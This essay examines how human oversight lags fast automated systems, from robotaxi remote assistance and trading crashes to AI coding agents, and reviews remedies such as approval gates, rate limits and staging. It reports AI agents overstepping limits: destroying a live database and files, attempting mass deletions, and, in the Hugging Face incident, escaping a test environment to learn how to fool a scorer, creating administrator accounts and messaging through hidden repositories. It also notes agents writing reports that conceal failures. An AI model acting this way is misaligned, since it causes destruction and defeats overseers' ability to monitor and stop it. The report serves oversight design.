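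Checking a remote assistant's advice doesn't always catch mistakes. The senator's office cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The office asks whether the assistant was looking at outdated information, but cites no evidence that this happened. An assistant with up-to-date information can also give bad advice, and a faster connection would not prevent that.

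Transmission delay matters more when a person drives the car remotely. Tesla allows this as a last resort to move a vehicle out of a bad position, at no more than 10 miles per hour. According to research the senator's office cites, remote driving can become dangerous at a delay of 300 milliseconds. A car going 10 miles per hour travels about 1.3 metres in that time. No study or federal standard has set a comparable limit for remote advice.

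Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. They don't watch particular cars. A request goes to whoever is free and has the right training, so a car doesn't have to wait for one busy person while another is idle. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people or makes fewer robotaxis available, which reduces the number of requests.

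If each request took an assistant 15 seconds and all 3,000 Waymo cars were in service, the 70 assistants would fall behind if each car asked for help more than about once every 11 minutes on average. They would need considerable spare capacity to keep waits short, especially when one event affects many cars, such as a power cut that puts out a city's traffic lights. None of the seven companies would tell the senator how often people help their vehicles, so outsiders can't calculate how close the staff are to falling behind.

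## Automated trading, where events end before anyone can react

Robotaxi companies design their cars to stay safe while a person works out an answer, but a share price can collapse and recover before anyone notices. Financial markets have one of the longest records of programs acting faster than the people responsible for them, and market rules now leave some decisions to machines and others to people.

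### Crashes shorter than a second

*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in share prices from 2006 to 2011, or roughly a dozen per trading day across the market. The paper, an early version of *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), defines a crash as a price ticking down at least ten times before ticking up and falling by more than 0.8%, all in under 1.5 seconds. A spike is the same movement upwards. One crash took 25 milliseconds.

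The researchers also reported that the distribution of price-move sizes changed when events became about as fast as human thought. Large price moves usually follow a power law, in which the frequency of moves of size x is proportional to x^(−α) for a constant α. With an α of 3, moves of 4% would be an eighth as common as moves of 2%. Events that lasted more than a second fitted such a curve well, but the fit broke down when the researchers included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds. Because a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, they concluded that only machines take part in the market on shorter timescales.

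They attribute the larger number of very short events to crowding. In their model, traders choose among 2^(m+1) strategies based on the last m price moves. Very fast programs have time to use only a little information, so m is small. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, so 100 programs would average about six per strategy, and those sharing a strategy would buy or sell together. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies, and few programs would share one. Typical price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders when the market is crowded, but only with the square root of that number when it is not.

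The match with human response time is suggestive, but response times vary too much between tasks to set a single limit. The price data also don't show who was trading, and Johnson and colleagues accept that ruling out other explanations may require that information.

### The rival explanation

In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) instead blame market rules for the crashes. They used the same definition and examined 5,140 events from four of the most volatile months of the period, September to November 2008 and May 2010.

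US shares trade on many exchanges at once. A rule protects the best price on each exchange, so a trader normally can't sell on one exchange while another displays a better price. But the rule doesn't protect the next-best prices on each exchange. A trader can also use an intermarket sweep order, which an exchange fills immediately without checking the others, because the trader has promised to send matching orders to them.

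Suppose exchanges A and B each have a buyer for 100 shares at $50.00. Behind that buyer, A has buyers for 100 shares at $49.50 and 100 more at $49.00, while B has buyers for 1,000 at $49.99. A trader sends sweep orders to sell 300 shares on A and 100 on B. The order on B uses up the protected price, so A can fill the remaining 200 shares of its order at $49.50 and $49.00. The price on A falls by 2%, although buyers on B would have taken those 200 shares at $49.99.

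Golub and colleagues traced 67.85% of the events to sweep orders and 4.64% to a similar effect when exchanges forward orders to each other. They couldn't classify the other 27.51%. In one case, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds through 58 trades, the last 57 of which were sweep orders.

This is stronger evidence than a match between two time scales, because each trade has a label for its order type. But the label doesn't show why someone sent the order, and the proportions might differ in calm months. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), which extends earlier work on 2007 and 2008 to cover 2014 and 2021, mentions the behaviour of human traders as another possible cause.

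The two explanations call for different remedies, but under either one the events end too quickly for a person to intervene. The average event in the sample studied by Golub and colleagues lasted 413 milliseconds. They suggest that regulators consider banning sweep orders, which would prevent many of the events without anyone having to react.

The effects lasted longer than the crashes. On the exchange where a crash occurred, the gap between the best buying and selling prices averaged 0.46% of the share price in the minute before and 1.32% in the minute after. So even after a crash was over, a person could still avoid a bad trade by waiting.

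### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, released their final joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length.

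At 2:32 pm in New York, a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The fund's program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. The extra trading made the fund's program sell faster. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 1,800 in the next. If the fast traders doubled that volume by reselling to each other, the program would aim to sell 3,600, even though no more long-term buyers had arrived.

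By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010), the account from CME, the exchange where the E-mini trades, reports that the price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second, with the last 6 points taking 5 milliseconds. Those last sales came from stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level and can push it down far enough to trigger more stop orders.

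CME's software, designed to catch such cascades, paused trading for five seconds, then reopened the market with an auction that set a single starting price. Trading resumed 0.75 points above the low, and the price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

The data company Nanex disputes the regulators' account of the cause and points to delays in price data and floods of quotes. In the regulators' account, reaction time mattered only in the final half-second, when nobody could have responded. The fund's program ran for 13 minutes before the pause, long enough for someone watching it to notice the falling price and switch it off.

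### What five seconds made possible

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried out no trades. A person already watching the E-mini with a price in mind could have cancelled an order or perhaps placed a new one. At an average reading speed, they could have read about 20 words of news, too few to find out why prices were falling, and they would not have had time to consult a colleague.

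Golub and colleagues cite evidence that fast traders can respond to a new price in 2 to 3 milliseconds. At 2.5 milliseconds per response, a program could reconsider its orders 2,000 times during the five-second pause. Most of the orders that arrived in that time may therefore have come from machines, although the regulators' quoted findings don't separate machine orders from human ones.

The pause could also have helped without anyone making a new decision. It kept each stop order from triggering the next, and the auction could match all the waiting buyers and sellers together.

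CME Group (2010) says the pause brought about the recovery by letting traders supply the missing orders. CME has an interest in that conclusion, and one can't tell from a single event what would have happened without the pause. But Kirilenko and colleagues' findings make it plausible that the market needed time for other buyers to arrive. The fast traders and other short-term intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000, so other buyers had to take the rest.

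The regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A pause can break a mechanical cascade before people understand the cause, but if prices are falling because of an event that people need to assess, five seconds may be too short to read even a paragraph about it.

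### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The failure at Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 lasted long enough for people to react many times. Knight was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the fault in Knight's order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

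Knight had installed new code on the router's servers to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003. A technician missed one of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so when orders with that setting reached the missed server, the old function started again. Power Peg used to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed shares, and nobody had tested Power Peg since, so it now kept sending orders.

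The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion in unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million.

The first warning came at about 8:01 am, when an internal system sent staff the first of 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Trading began at 9:30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

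Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened. It was in an account that collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

While the router kept trading, engineers looked for the fault. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Power Peg then started on those servers too, making the problem worse. The engineers had understandably blamed the newest change, much as a learning program can penalize a harmless action because it was the latest one.

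Faster reflexes would hardly have helped Knight. If the loss built up evenly, at about $170,000 per second, reacting one second sooner would have saved less than 0.04% of the total. Disconnecting the router after five minutes would have avoided almost 90% of it, and staff could have done that without understanding Power Peg. But Knight had no procedure telling them when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to diagnose it while it was still trading.

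An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million per second, so they would have passed that limit in less than a second. A limit that low might have blocked legitimate trades, but even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router in under a minute.

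### Machines stop the trading and people decide what next

The SEC adopted a rule on such limits in November 2010, almost two years before Knight's failure. It requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

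In the European Union, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms also need a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders, and a limit on how often a strategy can repeat. Once a strategy reaches that limit, it stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

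| Control | What it does | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Blocks a faulty or excessive order | The firm's software, before the order leaves |
| Price band | Rejects an order priced too far from the market | The exchange's software, as the order arrives |
| Trading halt | Stops trades for seconds or minutes | Usually the exchange's software |
| Real-time alert | Notifies staff of unexpected trading | The firm's software, within five seconds in the EU |
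| Kill function | Cancels a firm's unfilled orders | Usually a person |

Pre-trade limits and price bands have to work within milliseconds, so people set them in advance. An alert and a kill function leave the decision to a person, which works only if the damage builds up slowly enough for that person to act. Suppose Knight's staff had received an alert after five seconds and taken another minute to shut the router down. At the incident's average pace, the router would have made about 96,000 unwanted trades, and Knight would have lost around $11 million instead of $460 million. A 65-second response would be too slow to stop a crash that lasts 413 milliseconds.

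A kill function can't undo trades that have already gone through. If the faulty program keeps sending new orders, someone has to stop the program as well as cancel its existing orders.

Longer halts give people time to decide. Exchanges already had market-wide halts on the day of the Flash Crash, but at that time of day only a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index would have triggered one, and the index fell by just under 10%. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause, on every exchange, for any S&P 500 stock that moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The SEC wanted to allow time for more orders to arrive and a reasonable price to emerge. A person can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, compared with about 20 in five seconds. But the average event in Golub and colleagues' sample moved a price by only 2.45%, too little to trigger the pause.

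### A place where everyone can be stopped

All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so CME could pause it for everyone at once. Individual shares trade in many places, and in 2010 the exchanges had different rules. At 2:46:10 pm, the New York Stock Exchange switched trading in the consulting company Accenture to a slower mode. Trading continued elsewhere, and the price reached one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after the E-mini had begun to recover. Donohue believes orders moved to exchanges with fewer buyers and no similar safeguard. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

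Exchanges can also cancel trades made at clearly mistaken prices, which lengthens H, as Railway's 48-hour period for reversing deletions does. After the Flash Crash, however, exchanges applied different standards, so traders were unsure which trades would stand.

Most software agents don't work through anything like a central exchange. One agent may send commands to a cloud host, an email service and a payment company, and none of these can pause the agent's activity on the other two. Each service can set its own limits, but an agent blocked by one may continue elsewhere, as the sellers of Accenture shares did.

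## Software agents that outpace the people watching them

Trading programs send orders in milliseconds, faster than people can react. Software agents that write code or manage servers often take many seconds for each action, but people still fall behind because they have to understand an action before they can object to it.

### How much agents do

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 4,500 words a minute, nearly twenty times as fast as adults read.

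Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. At 100 tokens a second, an agent could write about 3,400 words in 45 seconds, which would take 14 minutes to read. In practice it writes less, because it also has to wait for commands to run.

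In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in late September. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

Some companies let agents run unsupervised for much longer. Nuro, one of the driverless-car companies in Senator Markey's inquiry, runs research agents overnight and has people review their finished work in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If an agent makes a mistake at 9 pm and an engineer finds it at 9 am, L is 12 hours.

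Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, recovered a July 2026 log of about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents, which had broken into its systems. The actions were spread over about 108 hours, or one every 22 seconds on average. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need 147 hours to check them all. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters, but even a minute per cluster would take 105 hours, almost as long as the attack lasted. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so a reviewer would also have had to find the few that mattered among thousands of failed ones.

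No single agent had to be fast to produce that many actions. An investigation described in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part. If the recovered log covers all of them, each took about 25 actions on average.

A larger group would be even harder to review. Suppose 10,000 agents worked on a mathematical proof for 88 hours, or 880,000 hours of work in total. Someone who spent one minute checking each of those hours would need about seven years of full-time work. A computer could check the final proof without anyone reading everything the agents wrote, but a valid proof wouldn't show whether an agent had done something harmful along the way.

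### Judging an action takes longer than reacting to it

A software agent's mistake may be a single command that looks much like the harmless ones before it, whereas a robot's mistake often develops visibly. A person watching a car drift towards the edge of the road, for example, can see it getting closer.

Suppose an agent acts every 20 seconds and its user sees a 200-word plan that might be dangerous. The user takes 50 seconds to read it, 60 to look up which database it refers to, and 10 to decide and press stop. L is then 2 minutes, and the agent begins 6 more actions in that time. In Mountain Car, a key press that came 0.6 seconds late was 4 actions behind. The software agent's overseer is therefore 2 actions further behind, even though the agent acts more than a hundred times more slowly than the simulated car.

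The two cases differ more in what one action can do. A wrong push delays the car by a fraction of a second. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its software, and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. An automatic check blocked the commands before they ran. Without that check, H could have been as short as the time the computer needed to carry out one command, while a person might have needed minutes to work out what that command would do.

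Reading an agent's command may not be enough to judge it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anyone can read such a command in a few seconds, but they have to find out whose job it is before they can judge it.

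The command can also affect more files than its text suggests. In the case of the 48,000 files allegedly deleted in 103 seconds, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder that leads to another location on the disk, so someone who sees a command to delete one may not realise which files it leads to. They might understand only when files start to disappear. If they then took a minute to stop the agent, it would delete about 28,000 files in that time, assuming an even pace.

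Software that checks commands has similar trouble. Anthropic tested its automatic check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the command as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user can judge what they agreed to better than any software can, but has to stop and think about it.

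People who lack the time to do this take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. But an agent may later add a command that wasn't in its plan, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes write reports that conceal their own failures.

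The user usually has other work to do as well. A programmer supervising a coding agent, unlike Uber's operators in Tempe, who had only to supervise the car, is also trying to finish a piece of software, and every careful check delays that work.

### What people do at approval prompts

An approval gate should remove the time pressure. Claude Code originally asked its users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people had responded:

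| Behaviour | Who was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a request to run a command or take another single action | Claude Code users | 97% of requests |
| Rejected a plan that Claude presented | Claude Code users | 39% of plans |
| Started with permission checks switched off | Interactive Claude Code sessions | 25% of sessions |
| Had ever skipped all checks, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | Claude Code users | 62% of users |
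| Refused a planted dangerous command | Paid testers | 13.6% of 1,053 testers |

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, since most of the requests were probably safe. If nearly all the commands deserved approval, either that rate or Anthropic's earlier figure of 93% could be about right. The much higher rejection rate for plans, 39%, suggests that people do engage with some questions. But it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, since users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

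The experiment with paid testers is more informative because the right answer was known. Anthropic recruited the testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because the command never ran.

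Of the 1,053 testers, 910 approved the dangerous command. They had as much time as they wanted and needed to read only one request, so slow reactions can't explain the result. About 17% of testers refused the command when it came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, differences between those people could explain some of the decline.

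Mackworth's participants missed a little over a quarter of the signals late in their watch, a far smaller share than these testers missed. But the participants' only task was to look for signals, while the testers were trying to get coding done.

The testers also had less to lose than a programmer working on a real project, who may read more carefully when their own database is at risk. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, which caught 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. The programmer Simon Willison, who wants more independent evidence for some of Anthropic's other safety claims, finds this one easy to believe. Willison (2026) writes, in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that asking people to click "OK" every few steps clearly won't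 make them behave safely.

Data from real work also suggest that harmful commands get past approval requests. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users could choose between the two modes, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did in each. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, which are presumably riskier than most.

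Careful review of every request would take much of the working day. Anthropic writes that developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to the requests. At two minutes each, 100 decisions would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. At two seconds each, they would take a little over 3 minutes, but a developer reading at average speed would have time for only about eight words per request.

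Habitual approval could do further damage if a developer trained the agent on people's answers. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which weakened oversight feeds back into training. In Anthropic's experiment, a program that treated each approval as positive feedback would have learned from 910 signals in favour of the dangerous command and 143 against it. The 910 approvals would be wrong even though, unlike late key presses in TAMER, they would be attached to the right action.

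### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to around 9%.

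Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop checking each step and watch for trouble instead. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions in a few months are unusually heavy users, and they may have worked this way from the start. If their turns are longer, they also have more time to interrupt.

The change matters because an interruption, unlike an approval, has to beat H. New users therefore mainly face the problem of attention, while experienced users also face a deadline.

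The reasons for interrupting suggest that few interruptions are emergency stops. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 of them:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical information or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
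| The user's requirements had changed | 5% |

Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't show how many. The study also doesn't show how many harmful actions the users failed to interrupt.

Corrections in words avoid much of the credit assignment problem that affected TAMER and COACH. A programmer can write "you changed the wrong configuration file", and the agent can find that action in its record even if the message arrives 20 actions later. This works only if the programmer has noticed the mistake and can identify it.

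The agent can also stop itself. On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. L does no harm during such a pause, but the agent has to recognise that it needs help. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic also studied 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It used Claude to judge from the surrounding text whether a person seemed to be involved. Some human involvement was visible for 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but 67% in complex ones. Long tasks have more steps, so approving each one is less practical. These figures could be too low, because a company may review an agent's work somewhere that Anthropic can't see.

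Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that acted every 20 seconds would take an irreversible action about every 42 minutes. Many of these would be harmless, since Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. A supervisor would therefore spend a long time watching for something rare, as Mackworth's radar operators did, and would have to catch it in the time one command takes.

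### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, two days to repair

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* while the company was still trying to recover from the database deletion. Most of the times below come from that account. Good Morning America reports the recovery.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | During a routine task in a test environment, the agent runs into a problem with its login details. It deletes the live database in about 9 seconds. |
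| Within 10 minutes | Crane publicly alerts Railway's chief executive and another senior employee. |
| Saturday | Car rental customers arrive to collect their vehicles, but the rental companies have no record of their bookings. |
| More than 30 hours after the deletion | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data. PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup. |
| Sunday | Railway restores the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive making contact with Crane. |

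Crane responded quickly, but H was too short for anyone to respond in time.

Closer attention might not have helped either. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. The command identified the storage volume by a string of letters and digits, and nine seconds was hardly long enough for someone reading it to look up the string and discover that it belonged to the live database.

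The decisive problem was excess permission. Crane had created the access token to add and remove web domains, but it allowed the agent to delete anything in the account. Crane writes that every Railway token effectively had full access. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones restricted to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. The agent's request would have failed with a token restricted to the test environment, no matter how fast the agent acted or whether anyone was watching.

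Railway kept separate copies in case of disaster, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to PocketOS. Once the right people were in contact, they restored the data in half an hour, so the difficulty of the work explains little of the delay. By then, PocketOS's customers had spent most of a weekend reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### Hugging Face: eleven days to notice

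People could have kept up with the attack on Hugging Face, at least in its early stages. OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which may have been impossible to solve. The agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate what the agents had done between 7 and 13 July.

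The dates below come from Hugging Face's log, Forlini's article, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | The agents take the first action in the recovered log. |
| 11 to 13 | The attack reaches its peak, mostly over a weekend. |
| 13 | The agents take the last action in the log. |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it detected an intrusion earlier in the week. It doesn't know which model was behind it. |
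| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data. |
| 19 | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems. |
| 20 | OpenAI contains that activity and finds evidence that its agents attacked Hugging Face. |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly takes responsibility. |
| 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work using the family of research models involved. |
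| 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model. |
| 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version from the same family. |

L was about 11 days, counting from the first action in the log to the day OpenAI discovered its own involvement. By that day, the last recorded action was a week old. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, it still thought it might be a victim.

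The response was slow because people weren't paying attention, and reaction time hardly mattered. OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and the company admits that some early signs could have led to a faster response. Stopping the test within two days of the first recorded action would have ended it before the attack peaked. That might still have been too late to prevent all the harm, since hundreds of agents were using one agent's discovery within hours, according to METR.

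OpenAI's response to the alert on 19 July supports this view. The alert concerned other agents, which had gained control of parts of OpenAI's own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 file repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. OpenAI had missed the earlier attack for days, but it responded within about a day once a warning reached someone.

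The attack also depended on access the agents weren't meant to have. OpenAI had intended to isolate them from the internet, and without a connection they could not have reached Hugging Face. But unlike the PocketOS agent, they got out by exploiting software flaws, so OpenAI couldn't have prevented the attack just by choosing a token with fewer permissions.

Hugging Face was also slow to respond. The agents spread through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the timing of the attack slowed its response. Its staff later used a language model to analyze the log and finished in hours what they say would normally have taken days.

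Stopping the agents took time too. OpenAI halted the cybersecurity test soon after it began to investigate the alert, but the research model was also running elsewhere. The company did not finish shutting down the related work it knew about until 23 July, and it found the last version six days later. S can therefore be days for a model that runs in many places at once, even after someone has decided to stop it.

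## Ways to give human judgement enough time

People can't read or judge much faster than they already do, so most remedies for slow oversight change something else:

| Remedy | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Approval gate | The agent waits, so L no longer has to be shorter than H |
| Rate limit | Δ becomes longer, so the agent does less during L |
| Delayed commitment, staging or undo | H becomes longer |
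| Early warning | The person starts to respond sooner |
| Automatic stop | Software responds in place of a person |

### Approval gates

*SemaClaw* (2026) describes a typical gate in a personal agent. When the agent tries to use a tool that needs the user's consent, the software takes four steps:

1. It pauses the agent before the tool runs.
2. It saves the request, including the tool's name, the exact inputs and the agent's reason.
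3. It sends the request to the user, who can approve, refuse or change it.
4. It runs the approved version, or tells the agent about the refusal so that the agent can try something else.

Because the software saves the request, the user can answer hours later and the agent can continue from the same place.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule for choosing which actions to hold. The gate holds an action if

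p < τ, or the action is irreversible, or its cost is more than B.

Here p is the estimated chance that the action will succeed, τ is a confidence threshold and B is the amount the agent may spend without asking. Suppose τ is 0.9 and B is $50. The agent can restart a test server without approval if p is 0.95 and the restart costs $2. It needs approval to permanently delete a file, even if p is 0.99.

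The rule depends on someone estimating p and recognising irreversible actions. The PocketOS agent guessed that its deletion would affect only a test environment, so a gate that relied on the agent's own estimates might have let the command through. A gate that treated every deletion of a storage volume as irreversible would have held it.

A gate also fails if the agent can reach the same result another way. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that approval often happens in a separate system, so the workflow software can't ensure that every route to the action includes it. For example, a website might ask for confirmation before deleting a file while the programming interface deletes it immediately. The paper proposes making approval a step in the workflow and enforcing the person's decision at the point where the action would take effect.

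Its design also records the evidence the person reviewed. A log that contains only the word "approved" doesn't show whether the reviewer saw the name of the live database. But a complete record doesn't make anyone read the request. Most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command even though they had unlimited time.

### What a gate costs

Suppose a group of agents takes 600 actions an hour and each review takes one minute. If the gate holds 2% of the actions for review, the 12 reviews take 12 minutes of each hour. If it holds 20%, the 120 reviews take two hours. One person can't keep up with that, and two people would have no spare time to clear a backlog when requests arrived in bunches.

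A single agent that stops at every held action sends no new requests while it waits, so the main drawback is that it works more slowly. If each action takes 6 seconds and 20% are held, the agent works for 30 seconds and then waits 60 seconds for the reviewer. It completes 200 actions an hour instead of 600, and the reviewer is busy for 40 minutes of that hour.

| Share of actions held | Review time needed for 600 actions | Actions per hour by one agent that waits |
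|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 5 min | 556 |
| 2% | 12 min | 500 |
| 10% | 60 min | 300 |
| 20% | 120 min | 200 |

The 0.8% in the first row is the share of actions that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's study of agents built by other companies. A gate that held only those actions would take little time overall, even if each review took several minutes. But it is hard to build software that picks them out reliably. If the software can't, the gate has to hold many harmless actions as well, or let some dangerous ones through.

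### Working on other steps during the wait

An agent can do other work while a person decides. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) describes a method by Gim and colleagues that lets a model make later tool calls before an earlier one finishes. The same method could handle approvals if the software treated the person's answer as the result of a slow tool call.

To do this safely, the software needs a map of which steps depend on which others. When the gate holds a step, the software also holds everything that depends on it and lets the rest continue. Suppose an agent has 30 steps left when the gate holds its request to delete an old table. Twelve depend on the deletion, and the other 18, such as updating the documentation, don't. At 6 seconds each, the 18 steps take 108 seconds, so a one-minute review causes no delay. A five-minute review leaves the agent idle for 192 seconds instead of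 300.

The map may be incomplete, because two steps can use the same file or budget with no reference to each other. The steps that continue can also make the request out of date, so the software should check the situation again before carrying out an approved action.

This method also increases the reviewer's load, because the agent keeps sending requests instead of pausing. At a 20% hold rate, the load rises from 40 minutes an hour back towards two hours. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) adds that when an agent does several things at once, it may take a harmful action before slower monitoring can intervene. The steps that don't depend on the held action therefore still need their own checks.

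### Rate limits

A rate limit makes the agent leave more time between actions. If a person takes two minutes to respond, an agent that acts every 20 seconds would have to become over six times slower to avoid starting another action in that time. Few users would accept that delay for everything an agent does.

Limiting only one kind of action is much less disruptive. In the alleged deletion of 48,000 files, a limit of ten deletions a minute would have cut the loss during a one-minute response from about 28,000 files to about ten. But a legitimate clean-up of 48,000 files would then take 80 hours, so users need a way to lift the limit for a particular job. Herrmann recommends that such changes expire automatically, so that nobody has to remember to restore the normal setting.

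A rate limit can't stop a single action that causes all the damage, like the command that deleted PocketOS's database. An agent can also write a script that deletes thousands of files and run it with one command, so the limit has to count deletions where the files are stored rather than the agent's commands. It also has to cover all the agents together, since 700 agents limited to ten deletions a minute each could still delete 7,000 files a minute.

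### Delayed commitment, staging and undo

With delayed commitment, a system accepts a command but carries it out later. For example, an email program can wait 30 seconds before sending a message so that the user has time to cancel. With staging, the agent works on a copy, and a separate step applies the result to the real system. Programmers already work this way when they keep changes on a separate branch until someone approves merging them into the protected main branch. *Guarded Commits* treats the merge as the irreversible action and puts the human approval just before it.

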